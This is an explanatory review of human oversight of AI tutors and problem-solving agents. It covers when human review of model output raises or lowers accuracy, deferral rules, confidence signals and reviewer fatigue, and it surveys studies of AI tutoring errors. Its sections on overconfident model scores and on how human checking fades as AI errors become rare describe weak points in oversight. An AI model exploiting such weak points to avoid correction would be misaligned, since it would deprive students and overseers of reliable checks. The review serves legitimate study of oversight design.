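# Human oversight of AI tutors and problem-solving agents: when human correction helps

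## What it means to keep a person in the loop of an AI tutor or problem-solving agent

A large language model (LLM) is a program, trained on text, that replies to text with text. Schools and companies now use LLMs to tutor students in subjects such as mathematics, writing and programming, and to do longer jobs such as building software. Many of these systems also let a person check and change what the model produces. A system is usually called human-in-the-loop if a person can change what it does or says while it works, or how it behaves later.

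The survey *LLM-Based Human-Agent Collaboration and Interaction Systems* (Zou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) argues for including a person because models make things up, go astray in long tasks, and can take actions that do real harm. A person can supply what the model lacks (a login, a constraint, some expertise), correct its output, or take over. This doesn't guarantee a better result, because the person may miss the error or change something that was right. The person's time also costs money, whether or not the result improves.

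An LLM by itself only answers, but developers can turn it into an agent by giving it a goal and adding code that lets it take several steps and use tools, such as a web browser or a store of notes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls these tools and the code around them "scaffolding". A chat tutor is a fairly simple agent. Its goal is for a student to understand something, and most of its steps are messages.

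### A tutoring session, turn by turn

Suppose the exercise is to solve 3(x + 2) = 18, which gives x = 4. A student who multiplies the x by 3 but not the 2 writes 3x + 2 = 18 and gets x = 16/3. *Misconception Acquisition Dynamics in Large Language Models* (Liu et al., 2026) lists this among the common algebra mistakes as "ignoring distribution". Other mistakes on its list give different answers. Multiplying only the 2 gives x = 12, and adding the 3 instead of multiplying gives x = 13. So the wrong answer is often a decent clue to the student's misconception.

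Older tutoring software relied on experts to write rules for the correct steps and the errors they expected, and to attach a hint to each. When a student typed 3x + 2, the program matched the line to a rule and showed the hint. Tithi, Fazeli and colleagues (2026) note in *Data-Driven Hints in Intelligent Tutoring Systems* that writing these rules and hints takes a great deal of expert labour, and that students take paths nobody predicted. Later programs drew hints from the recorded solutions of earlier students, which saved labour but left gaps where too few students had taken the same path.

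An LLM tutor doesn't need the rules or the records. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team, Google and Eedi, 2025) reports a test of one under human supervision on Eedi, a mathematics platform that UK schools use. When a student answers wrongly, the platform assembles a prompt containing the question, the student's answer, a note on the likely misconception and standing instructions, such as to ask one question at a time and not to give the answer away. The model then drafts a message. For the student above, it might ask for the values of 3(x + 2) and 3x + 2 when x is 1. These are 9 and 5, so the two expressions can't be the same. After each reply, the model drafts another message based on the conversation so far, until the student has corrected the mistake or wants to leave.

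The big change for oversight is that the student is now the first person to read the tutor's message, unless somebody steps in. The LLM writes each message new, whereas in the older software an expert had written every hint before any student saw it.

In discussions of human oversight, a *correction* is a human change to the model's output or course of action, such as rewriting a message in which the tutor accepts 3x + 2 as right, or deleting one that gives away the solution. Helping the student fix the slip with the bracket is the tutor's job, and isn't a correction in this sense.

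### Where a person can step in

A teacher can first intervene before the session, by writing the instructions, supplying a rubric (a written standard for judging answers), or adding a note that students tend to forget the second term in the bracket. One such line reaches every later student with almost no extra work, but only if the teacher anticipated the problem.

At the other extreme, a tutor reads every message. In *draft review*, the design used on Eedi, the model writes each message and the tutor approves, edits or replaces it before it goes out. The tutor has a chance to catch every error, including those nobody foresaw, but must also give attention to the many messages that were fine, and the student has to wait.

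A *suggestion design* reverses the roles. The human tutor runs the session and requests AI suggestions when they seem useful, as with Tutor CoPilot, a tool for online mathematics tutors. A bad suggestion does no damage unless the tutor uses it.

Agents that act on the world, by changing files or spending money, usually have checkpoints. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of how developers build such systems, describes three common patterns. The agent can pause for approval before any step with consequences, act first and show the result for inspection, or run freely until a warning sign, such as low confidence or an irreversible action, makes it stop and ask. Engineers sometimes reserve the phrase "in the loop" for approval in advance. In *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026), a person "on the loop" watches and intervenes only in exceptional cases. That study found human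 approval in 36% of the agent set-ups in a public collection, mostly where actions were destructive, financial or visible to outsiders.

A person can also read transcripts afterwards and mark what went wrong. This comes too late to help that student, so it is useful only if the marks change the model's later behaviour, which depends partly on the form of the feedback. Zou and colleagues note that ratings are quick to collect but carry little information about what to improve, whereas a direct edit takes more effort but shows the fix. For example, a thumbs-down on the algebra message could mean that the mathematics was wrong or only that the tone was.

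It also matters who the person is. An experienced tutor will probably spot at a glance that 3x + 2 is wrong, and will also sense when a student has had enough questions. A novice tutor may catch the algebra error but miss that the student is bored. A teacher knows the class but can't read thirty conversations at once. The student reads everything but is poorly placed to notice mistakes in material they are still learning. Someone using an AI agent for software or travel tasks knows what they wanted but often can't judge the agent's steps.

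In August 2026, Stanford's National Student Support Accelerator (NSSA), which studies tutoring programmes, set out a simpler classification. Its *AI Tutoring is Not a Monolith* sorts tutoring by "relational intensity", roughly how close and steady the human relationship with the student is.

| Arrangement | Who deals with the student | NSSA's rating of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Human tutoring without AI | A live tutor | Robust; highly effective |
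| Human tutoring with AI support | A live tutor, with AI help behind the scenes | Emerging; potentially as effective or more so |
| AI tutoring with human support | The AI, with a person who oversees and intervenes | Emerging; results depend on implementation |
| AI-only tutoring | The AI | Emerging; effectiveness unknown |

NSSA's map is useful for a school deciding what to buy. It is less useful for working out whether correction helps, because it tracks the relationship and not whether a person checks the AI's output. It puts the Eedi trial, where tutors vetted every message, under AI tutoring with human support. The same heading covers a pair of trials in two school districts where adults had a very different job, which was to check in on children and encourage them to keep using a reading program.

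### Solving a problem and teaching someone to solve it

Task accuracy is a sensible measure of success for an agent whose job is to fix a bug, but not for a tutor. A model that replies "3x + 6 = 18, so x = 4" has made no error, but the student may have learned nothing from it.

Skill at solving problems and skill at teaching can conflict. *MathTutorBench* (2025), a set of tests for LLM mathematics tutors, showed that specialising a model for teaching reduced some of its problem-solving skill, and that strong solvers often taught poorly. *From Solver to Tutor* (2026) found a similar trade-off in newer models. A reviewer who checks messages only for mathematical mistakes will therefore approve a correct reply that gives away the answer. Older tutoring research calls the underlying difficulty the *assistance dilemma*, because too little help leaves the student stuck and too much does the learning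 for them.

A tutor should be judged by what the student can later do without help, which can differ greatly from what the student does with help. Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave about 1,000 high-school students in Türkiye different versions of GPT-4 for mathematics practice. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Walker, Fesler and colleagues, November 2026) reports that students with an ordinary chat interface got better practice grades but then did 17% worse on an exam without AI. A version that used teacher-provided guidance and withheld answers reduced this harm.

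The same gap appears when people review AI text. In a trial by Lu and colleagues (2026), also in the review, teaching assistants at a US university could adopt, edit or discard AI-suggested comments on student essays. They gave more and better feedback in the same time. The students' revisions improved, but their scores on a later test were not significantly higher.

Some later answers are better tests of the help than others. On Eedi, a student retries the same question right after the help, and with one of four options already ruled out, a pure guess succeeds a third of the time. The first question of the next topic is a better test because it measures *transfer*, which is success on something new without help.

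### Three comparisons

If a study finds that students do well with an AI tutor under human supervision, how to interpret that finding depends on what they are compared with. In an invented example, 50% of students solve a new problem after reading a worksheet, 60% after working with a human tutor, 70% after working with an AI tutor alone, and 68% after working with the AI tutor and a human supervisor together.

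Students with both a human tutor and an AI did 18 points better than students who had only a worksheet. This shows that the combination works better than ordinary materials, but not how much of the gain came from the human and how much from the AI.

The human-AI pair outperforms the human tutor by 8 points. A school that already employs tutors needs this comparison because it shows the effect of adding the AI. But the gain might come entirely from the AI, and could be just as large if the supervisor approved every message without reading it.

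Only the comparison with the AI alone measures what the supervisor adds, and here the AI with a supervisor did 2 points worse. Without an AI-only group, the result would have looked like a success. This comparison still doesn't quite isolate the effect of correction, because supervisors also encourage students, slow things down, or make the session feel more serious. To isolate it, a researcher would have to keep the supervisor in place and send some randomly chosen drafts without the edits.

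Most studies don't compare a supervised model with an unsupervised one. The LearnLM Team's trial on Eedi had groups helped by human tutors alone and groups given pre-written hints, but none helped by an unsupervised model. The Tutor CoPilot trial compared tutors who had AI suggestions with tutors who didn't.

The wider literature on people working with AI has the same gap. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and pool 1,955 measured effects from 420 papers on generative AI. It expresses each effect as Hedges' g, the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the spread of the scores. Human-AI pairs beat humans alone by 0.53, a medium-sized gain. Only 171 of the effects came from experiments that also measured the AI alone, and in those the pairs did worse than the better of the two partners, by 0.35. *When combinations of humans and AI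 are useful* (2024), by the same researchers, found the same pattern with mostly older kinds of AI. The researchers call a gain over the human alone "human augmentation" and a gain over both partners "human-AI synergy".

The second result is easy to overstate. The better partner is sometimes the human, so a team that does worse than its better partner hasn't always done worse than the AI alone. Results also varied enormously between experiments, the human audits of the automated pipeline were small, and most of the tasks didn't measure learning. Still, the result should end the assumption that adding a person to a capable model must help.

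### How much evidence there is

Much of the research on AI tutoring is poor. *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings* (Barshay, 2026) describes 39 meta-analyses of AI in education, all of which found substantial benefits. Patrick O'Neill, a community college professor, audited 14 of them and found impossible statistics, references to papers that don't exist, and comparisons that had little to do with AI. In one underlying study, nursing students who had three hours a week with an instructor using AI outscored students who had no study sessions.

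A count of sound studies is therefore more informative than another average. The November 2026 review from Stanford's AI Hub for Education covers 52 papers with strong causal evidence, up from 20 in March. Most are randomized controlled trials, which assign people to conditions by chance so that researchers can attribute later differences to the conditions. Walker and colleagues began the update with 868 newly added papers, of which 32 met their standard. Much of the student research comes from universities rather than schools, and none of it yet shows whether learning gains last long term.

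Of the 52 papers, 42 concern tools for students and 12 concern tools for educators. The two papers in both groups come closest to studying a person and an AI jointly teaching the same student. One is the Eedi trial, and the other, by Ferman and colleagues (2021), predates today's chatbots but did include an AI-only group. About 19,000 students in Brazil received feedback on their writing from software alone, from software and human graders, or from neither. The software raised essay scores. Adding graders raised them no further, although students thought the feedback was better. The graders worked independently, so the trial tested the effect of adding human feedback rather than having people correct the software's feedback.

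## The arithmetic of correction: when review raises accuracy and when it lowers it

A person who reviews a model's answers raises accuracy only if they fix more wrong answers than they introduce by changing right ones. Whether they do depends on how accurate the model already is and on three facts about the reviewer.

Let *a* be the share of outputs that are correct before review. The *detection rate*, *d*, is the share of wrong outputs the reviewer notices. The *repair rate*, *r*, is the share of noticed errors the reviewer corrects. The *spoil rate*, *s*, is the share of correct outputs the reviewer makes worse. Detection and repair have separate terms because people can notice an error without correcting it. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checking an AI judge of teaching videos caught 44% of planted errors but rarely changed their own ratings.

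Of the correct outputs, a share 1 − *s* survives review. Of the wrong ones, the reviewer repairs a share *d* × *r*, or *dr*. Accuracy after review is therefore

*a*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *a*)*dr*

and subtracting the original accuracy, *a*, leaves the gain:

(1 − *a*)*dr* − *as*

The gain is zero when *a* = *dr*/(*dr* + *s*). Review helps if the model is less accurate than this break-even point and does harm if the model is more accurate.

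A hypothetical reviewer who notices 60% of errors, repairs 80% of those, and spoils 3% of correct outputs fixes 48% of all errors. The break-even point is an initial AI accuracy of 0.48/0.51, or about 94%, above which this reviewer lowers accuracy.

| Accuracy before review | Errors repaired per 100 outputs | Correct outputs spoiled per 100 outputs | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 14.4 | 2.1 | +12.3 points |
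| 90% | 4.8 | 2.7 | +2.1 points |
| 97% | 1.4 | 2.9 | −1.5 points |

The reviewer is equally skilled in all three rows. A better model simply leaves less to repair and more to spoil.

When a model is very accurate, preventing needless edits can help more than catching more errors. If the same reviewer noticed 90% of errors rather than 60%, the break-even point would rise only to 96%, so reviewing the 97% model would still lower its accuracy. Cutting the spoil rate from 3% to 1% instead would raise the break-even point to 98%. A rule like "change a message only if you can say what is wrong with it" might do this, although it would probably let a few more errors through.

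### What a review costs

A review also has to be worth the reviewer's time. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each review costs 50p and each extra correct output is worth £20. At 90% accuracy, reviewing 100 outputs costs £50 and produces 2.1 more correct ones, worth £42, so review loses £8 even though it raises accuracy.

*Counting the Bandages* (2026) set up a similar trade-off for AI reviewers checking AI-written drafts. The instructions counted each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as 10 hours. A full check took nine lookups, or 27 minutes, so checking everything was worthwhile only if the error rate was above 4.5% (27 minutes divided by 600). The reviewers mostly checked either everything or nothing, and switched near that point. They caught 32% of the faulty drafts with one lookup, 48% with three and all of them with nine. The detection rate therefore depends on how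 much time someone is willing to spend on checking, and isn't a fixed trait of the reviewer.

### Choosing what to review

Reviewing every output is often wasteful. Suppose the model is 90% accurate, and a warning sign flags 20 of every 100 outputs, including 7 of the 10 errors. If the hypothetical reviewer checks only those 20, they repair 3.36 errors on average and spoil 0.39 of the 13 correct outputs. Accuracy rises by 2.97 percentage points, compared with 2.1 when all 100 are reviewed, and at 50p a review the cost is £10 instead of £50.

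Less review gives a better result because 96% of the other 80 outputs are already correct, which is above the break-even point, so reviewing them would lower accuracy by 0.87 points. By the same arithmetic, a single output is worth reviewing if its chance of being wrong is above *s*/(*dr* + *s*), which is 5.9% for this reviewer. Including the cost of a review raises the threshold to about 11%.

A *deferral rule* sends certain cases to a person, either to check the model's draft or to answer instead of the model. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes the ideal rule for when the person answers instead, which is to send a case to the person whenever the person's chance of getting it right is higher than the model's. Nobody knows those chances, so developers train a second program to estimate them from past cases, a method called *learning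 to defer*. Nalisnick and colleagues prove that this program must identify fairly precisely where each partner is better. That becomes impossible when the person relies on information the system can't observe, such as a tutor's memory of what confused this student last week.

Whether to defer to a human also depends on the cost of review. In the content-moderation experiments of *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), a human review cost about 0.64 times as much as an undetected mistake. At that ratio, even a flawless reviewer is worth calling only when the model's answer has at least a 64% chance of being wrong.

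### What a useful confidence signal must do

Most deferral rules rely on a confidence score. A developer can ask the model to state its confidence as a number, ask it the same question several times and count how often its answers agree, or compute the entropy (roughly, the spread) of the probabilities it gives to possible next words.

Confidence scores help a reviewer choose which answers to check only if wrong answers get lower scores than right ones, a property called *discrimination*. People often judge the scores by their *calibration* instead. A model is calibrated if, for example, 90% of the answers it rates at 90% confidence are right. A model that is right 90% of the time and reports 90% confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its scores can't help someone with time to check 20 answers in 100 decide which 20 to check. *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (2026) measures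 discrimination with AUROC, the chance that a random correct answer has a higher score than a random wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

A badly calibrated score can still be useful. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open problems in geometric analysis and estimate its chance of settling each one. The percentages were unreliable, but they still distinguished the more promising problems reasonably well (AUROC 0.714).

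Confidence scores are harder for a reviewer to use when they bunch at the top of the scale. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of question-answering agents from six labs, GPT-5.6 Sol's stated confidence was about 98%, but its answers were right about 82% of the time. Nearly all its scores fell between 90 and 100, so they did little to help a reviewer choose which answers to check. Across the six labs, 72% of the wrong answers came with a confidence of 80 or more.

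People who see an AI's confidence scores seem to benefit when those scores better separate right answers from wrong ones. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) compared AI advisers that were all 66% accurate but differed in how well their confidence did this. The better the separation, the more likely a person working with the AI was to outperform either one alone.

Accuracy alone therefore doesn't determine how much human review a system needs. *READY or Not* (2026) proposes a way to measure the reliability and oversight burden of AI agents in businesses. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites that paper's comparison of two systems whose unaided accuracy differed by 0.3 points. Reaching 76% reliability required human review of 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's.

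Detecting errors helps only if the reviewer can fix them. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested deferral on 952 questions about factual knowledge, long documents and deception. GPT-5-mini alone got 68.9% right, and a majority vote of ordinary people got 49.9%. The best deferral rule reached 69.3%, a gain the study could not distinguish from chance. The model was wrong and the people right on only 8.9% of questions, so even perfect deferral would have reached only about 78%. The confidence scores were also a poor guide to which questions those were, and on the deception tasks they were no better than guessing. Experts might have done much better, particularly on the science questions.

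Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, rank answers for review by the estimated chance that each is wrong, multiplied by how fixable the error is and how much harm it does, and divided by the cost of review. They tested this on 720 answers, half of them wrong, with time to review 144. Ranking by risk alone and ranking by their formula both filled the queue almost entirely with wrong answers, but ranking by risk selected about 43 fixable errors and their formula selected about 102. They used fixed rules to decide which errors were fixable and had no human reviewers, so the test shows only that the ranking method can greatly change how many fixable errors are selected for review.

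### Where the formula breaks down

The formula counts all errors equally, but a tutor's message that confirms a false rule of algebra is much worse than a clumsy sentence. With the 97% accurate model, the hypothetical reviewer repairs 1.44 errors and creates 2.91 in every 100 outputs. Ignoring its cost, review would still be worthwhile if the repaired errors were on average more than about twice as harmful as the new ones. In Park and colleagues' test, the queue with more fixable errors also left more harm unreviewed, by about 12 points on their severity-weighted measure, because easy numerical slips displaced more serious mistakes.

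The formula also assumes that each output is either right or wrong. But a tutor can often choose between several good hints, and a reviewer who swaps one for another uses time without fixing or introducing an error. Two experienced tutors may disagree about whether the new hint is better.

Reviewers also get tired or bored. If the invented reviewer's detection rate fell from 60% to 30%, the break-even point would drop from 94% to 89%, and reviewing the 90% accurate model would slightly lower its accuracy. Some evidence suggests that attention fades this fast. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people supervised an AI agent whose work sometimes contained defects that gave no visible warning. Right after an obvious failure, they resolved 12 of 24 such defects. When one correct task came in between, they resolved 1 of 11. The samples are small, and the paper describes the result as suggestive.

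A more accurate model could make this worse, since the reviewer sees fewer errors. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who found that the pay needed to keep reviewers careful rises sharply as AI errors become rare. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proves more generally that if pay depends only on the accuracy of the final work, the cost of sustaining any effort grows without limit as the AI approaches perfection, because a reviewer who passes everything unread will earn nearly as much as one who checks.

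Reviewers can also improve, but they need to find out which of their changes were right. Most experiments on people working with AI haven't given them this feedback.

### What experiments on human-AI pairs have found

The 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 370 effects from 106 experiments in 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. On the Hedges' g scale, human-AI pairs beat humans alone by an average of 0.64 but did worse than the better partner alone by 0.23. Pairs beat the better partner by 0.46 when that partner was the human, but fell short of it by 0.54 when it was the AI.

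Under the correction formula, if a reviewer always replaces the AI's answer with their own, which is right with probability *h*, accuracy after review is *h*. The gain is *h* − *a*, so this reviewer helps only if they are more accurate than the AI. A reviewer who is less accurate overall can still help, but only by leaving most answers alone and changing those they have good reason to change.

One set of experiments in the meta-analysis used the same design and equally accurate AI for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and the two together 69%. In identifying birds, the AI was also right 73% of the time, people 81%, and the two together 90%. People must therefore have corrected at least 63% of the AI's errors about birds, and made at least 5% of its correct answers about hotel reviews wrong. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest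 that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

Medical studies provide enough data to calculate these rates. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, tabulate seven studies in which clinicians made a diagnosis, saw an AI's answer and then made a final decision. In a study of knee scans, the AI was right 80% of the time. Radiologists fixed 66% of its errors but rejected 20% of its correct answers, so accuracy fell to 77%. In a study of bowel endoscopy, the AI was right 73% of the time. Clinicians fixed only 42% of its errors but rejected just 5.5% of its correct answers, so accuracy rose to 80%.

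The pair beat both partners in three of the seven studies. In the other four, the AI was more accurate than the clinicians. Clinicians in those four studies who were wrong when the AI was right kept their answer 66% of the time, while those who were right when the AI was wrong gave up theirs only 14% of the time. These counts, from Campagner and colleagues, suggest that the clinicians trusted the AI too little, perhaps because they had already committed to a diagnosis. That is nearly the opposite of the "dominance trap" the paper warns of, in which people lean on a strong AI and stop correcting it. Someone who sees the model's draft first, as in draft review, may be more inclined to accept it.

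The 2024 average also has weaknesses. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the loss disappears in the studies from 2022 and 2023 alone. About 85% of the effects came from tasks with a fixed set of options. In open-ended creation tasks, which are closer to writing a tutor's message, pairs did better than the stronger partner alone by 0.19, but with only 34 effects this could be chance.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, object that the experiments gave people little chance to learn. They re-examined all 74 papers and found that the typical study had one session, about 30 trials, no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Only 10 papers included such feedback. When the AI explained its answers but participants got no feedback, human–AI pairs fell short of the better partner by 0.31.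 With both explanations and feedback, pairs tended to beat the better partner by about 0.3, but this estimate rests on 24 effects and is very uncertain. None of the papers randomly varied whether people got feedback, so other differences between the studies could explain the pattern.

The 2026 update, *AutoAnalysis*, is stronger evidence that newer AI hasn't removed the problem. It found that pairs did worse than the better partner alone, based on 54 experiments, and it shares almost no studies with the 2024 paper. When Vaccaro and colleagues removed eight outliers, the loss shrank from 0.35 to 0.20. Pairs did better in experiments that gave the person and the AI different parts of the task. The 2024 paper had found only three experiments that fixed such a division in advance. The newer comparison is still only a correlation, since experiments that divided the work may have differed from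 the rest in other ways.

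## What AI tutors get wrong and how often people notice

An AI tutor helping a student solve 3(x + 2) = 18 could get the mathematics wrong, for example by saying that x is 5. It could misjudge the student's work, by praising the incorrect expansion 3x + 2 = 18 or by objecting when the student correctly divides both sides by 3 first. It could also get all of this right and still teach badly, by giving away the answer, asking more questions when the student has had enough, or explaining brackets at length to someone who only made a slip.

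AI tutors make far fewer plain mathematical errors than they did a few years ago. Misjudgements and poor teaching seem more persistent, and a reviewer who checks only the mathematics won't find them.

### Mistakes in the mathematics

Wrong answers used to be the obvious problem with AI tutors. The GPT-4 chatbot in the Turkish school trial solved the mathematics problems correctly only half the time, according to The Hechinger Report, an education news outlet. Its arithmetic was wrong 8% of the time and its method 42% of the time, so someone who checked only the calculations would have missed most of the errors.

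AI-written hints also contain errors. *The promise and limits of LLMs in constructing proofs and hints* (2025) tested four models on 358 problems in propositional logic, the study of how statements joined by words like "and", "or" and "if" follow from one another. The researchers then had the best model write hints for 1,050 situations that students had reached in a logic tutor. Only 75% of the hints were accurate. Human experts rated a fifth of the hints, giving high marks for clarity and consistency but lower marks for explaining why the hint was useful. Inaccurate hints can evidently still be clear, so reviewers can't count on unclear writing to reveal errors.

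Imperfect help can still be useful. Pardos and Bhandari (2024), using much weaker models than today's, found that help written by ChatGPT produced learning gains in mathematics equivalent to those from help written by human tutors.

Newer models seem to avoid most of the plain errors that older ones made in school mathematics. *AI mathematics tutors weaker than human counterparts* (Cambridge University Press & Assessment, 1 December 2026) describes a study that found teaching mathematics with AI to be fast and largely accurate, but less effective than one-to-one human tuition. Something other than accuracy must therefore explain the difference.

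Some of the remaining factual errors are much easier to notice than others. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025) examined LLM feedback on statistics exams. In one case, the feedback mentioned birds and fish when the question was about owning dogs and cats. This would briefly confuse a student, who would probably notice the mistake. Other feedback explained a statistical concept wrongly in fluent, convincing prose. The paper describes these errors as working "silently" and predicts that they do more lasting harm, because a student who spots an error may even learn from working out what is wrong. The paper assumes this rather than measuring it, although an experiment with planted errors supports part of the claim.

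### Misjudging the student's work

A tutor can know the answer to a problem and still misjudge whether a student's half-finished attempt is on the right track. Older tutoring software offers a good way to test this, because its rules specify which steps are acceptable at each point in a problem. In *TutorGym*, Weitekamp, Siddiqui and MacLellan (2025) connected four models from 2024 to existing tutoring programs covering 223 topics. At many points in each problem, they asked the models to judge whether a given step was correct and, separately, to produce a correct next step. They checked the responses against the software's rules.

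The models produced a correct next step between 36% and 71% of the time, depending on the model and the program. None recognised more than half of the wrong steps as wrong. Some models did better than chance, meaning they approved right steps more often than wrong ones, and others did worse, although Weitekamp and colleagues describe the performance as no better than chance. The results below are for the Apprentice Tutors, the only one of the three sets of programs for which the researchers had records of real students' steps. The researchers also added wrong steps generated by a model.

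| Model | Right steps it approved | Wrong steps it approved | Correct next step when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 87% | 53% | 64% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 88% | 78% | 50% |
| GPT-4o | 75% | 50% | 71% |
| DeepSeek-v2.5 | 82% | 51% | 58% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's approval was somewhat informative here, because it approved right steps 33 percentage points more often than wrong ones. On another set of programs, Claude 3.5 Haiku approved 92% of right steps and 89% of wrong ones, so its approval was barely informative. On the third, GPT-4o approved 57% of wrong steps and only 28% of right ones, so a step it approved was more likely to be wrong than one it rejected.

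Suppose that 70 of a student's 100 steps are right and that GPT-4o judges the steps as accurately as it did on the Apprentice Tutors. It would object to about 18 right steps and 15 wrong ones, and accept the other 15 wrong steps. More than half of its objections would be mistaken. To catch all its errors, a human supervisor would have to check both the steps it accepted and the steps it objected to.

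The test probably understates how well even these models could tutor by chat. They received each screen as structured data, with no practice on the program, and some programs allow dozens of acceptable next actions. When Weitekamp and colleagues let two of the models see earlier steps and how they were marked, the models' error rates followed a curve much like human students'. The researchers suspect that the examples mostly showed where and in what order to enter answers, and taught little mathematics. Some of the original errors therefore probably came from not understanding the software.

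The student who divides 3(x + 2) = 18 by 3 poses a subtler problem, because a correct step may differ from the one in the tutor's solution. *Confirming Correct, Missing the Rest* (Yasir, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this in propositional logic, where a program can list every valid step. Suppose a student knows "if A then B" and "A", and has to prove "B". The best step is to conclude "B". Rewriting the first statement as "not A, or B" is valid but brings the student no closer to the proof, and concluding "not B" is wrong.

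Yasir and colleagues took 516 partly finished proofs from the records of a logic tutoring program used in a university discrete mathematics course. They had seven models play the student by writing the next step and the reasoning behind it, then had the same models judge those steps and write feedback. Each model did this three times, with different information each time, which produced 10,836 pairs of a step and its feedback. All seven scored 94% to 99% at recognising the best step, on a measure that counts both misses and false alarms, but they did much worse on the rest.

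| Model | Valid but longer steps it called wrong | Wrong steps it called valid |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 39% | 29% |
| o3 | 41% | 30% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 13% | 71% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 17% | 69% |
| Qwen3-32B | 55% | 28% |
| Mistral Large | 26% | 54% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 91% | 6% |

Gemini and DeepSeek were lenient and let most mistakes pass, whereas Llama was strict and rejected almost anything that departed from the expected path, though its figures come from a small sample. An overall accuracy score would not show this difference. Supervisors should focus on checking a lenient model's praise and a strict model's objections.

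Giving the models more information barely improved their performance. In one version the model saw only the correct next step, and in another it saw the full solution with the rule and the statements to apply it to. The choice of model explained more than 95% of the variation in performance, while the amount of information explained less than 1%.

In the third version, the model also received the first version's feedback and had to review it, as a human reviewer might. It often repeated the first version's mistake. In one case, the student began with "it is not true that G is false and B is true" and concluded that G and B are both true, which doesn't follow because B might be false. The first version praised the student for the rule they had used. The reviewing model had been given the correct solution, but it called the step "a good attempt" and suggested using another rule first, without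 saying that the conclusion was wrong. Yasir and colleagues mention earlier work in which a second model did make feedback more precise, with less praise, so the evidence on automatic checking is mixed.

These rates may not hold in a classroom, because the students were simulated. The number of pairs also implies that each model judged only its own steps. A model that made a mistake as the student seems more likely to accept it as the tutor, so it might catch a real student's mistake more easily. All seven models are also old by the standards of late 2026, and current ones would probably do better on formal logic.

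Newer models still have difficulty judging students' work when quality is a matter of degree. *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays* (University of Cambridge, 2026) describes a test of three leading AI systems, including the versions of Claude and ChatGPT current in April 2026, on more than 750 undergraduate essays. The systems gave the same degree class as human markers only about half the time, though a perfect match was never possible because human markers also disagree with one another. The systems also often misjudged the best and worst essays.

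### Teaching badly without saying anything false

When a tutor gives away an answer, the answer is usually correct. Students in the Turkish trial often simply asked the chatbot for the answer, according to The Hechinger Report.

Other faults are harder to define. *Large Language Models Approach Expert Pedagogical Quality in Math Tutoring* (2025) finds that models come close to expert tutors in the quality of their replies to mistakes, but teach in a different style. It cites earlier work in which human tutors tended to focus on one thing at a time, while models more often packed several kinds of feedback into one message. A student who needed one question may get a compliment, an explanation, a hint and a question. The paper also cites evidence that a model can write feedback that looks suitable without having worked out whether the student's answer was wrong.

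The December 2026 study from Cambridge University Press & Assessment suggests that weak feedback now matters more than wrong mathematics. *AI tutors ‘less effective’ than humans for teaching maths* (2026), published by the education magazine Tes, reports that one AI tool struggled to give students high-quality feedback. It also reports the researchers' warning that the evidence base for AI tutors is "lacking", while the UK government plans to offer them to disadvantaged students. If a tutor is largely accurate but gives weak feedback, a human supervisor has to be able to improve the teaching, which takes much more skill than checking an answer.

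*How can we … examine the impact of interactions with LLM chatbot tutors* (University of Cambridge, 2025) describes a separate experiment that gives some idea of what a human adds. The researcher gave about 150 sixth-form students, aged 16 to 18, eight mathematics questions above the level expected of them. Each student was randomly assigned to get help from a human teacher, a simplified version of Khan Academy's AI tutor, or a web search without AI. Both the teacher and the AI gave hints rather than answers.

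In *研究：AI辅导学生掌握难题方面表现不及教师*, Zhang (2026) reported for the Chinese news agency Xinhua that students with a human teacher solved the most problems. These students also reported the largest drop in difficulty between the first and second 20-minute rounds. Students with the AI tutor reported more effort in the second round than those with the teacher. Afterwards, 19.2% of the AI group felt stressed, compared with 5.8% of the teacher group and 32% of the web-search group. The lead researcher thought the AI helped students persist, while teachers were better at noticing confusion and frustration and adjusting to them.

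That explanation is plausible, but the experiment took place in one school, and the difference in stress between the AI and teacher groups comes to about seven students. The students also had help while they solved the problems, so the result doesn't show that they could later do more without it. More effort could mean productive struggle, but it could also mean the hints were worse.

A person reading a transcript would find it hard to correct an AI tutor that presses on too long, because each message may be reasonable by itself. The problem only appears when the reader considers the whole conversation and guesses how the student feels. Draft review, in which a human tutor approves the AI's messages one at a time, at least shows the reviewer each new reply from the student.

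### How often students notice

When nobody reviews the tutor's messages, students are the only people who can catch its errors. To test how well they do this, Li and colleagues at Stevens Institute of Technology built a chatbot for introductory statistics, programmed it to make some mistakes and put it in an online course (Stevens News). *Can learners navigate imperfect generative pedagogical chatbots* (2025) reports that most participants struggled to detect the factual errors, even with reading materials and internet access. The errors they missed reduced their learning and their confidence in their own ability.

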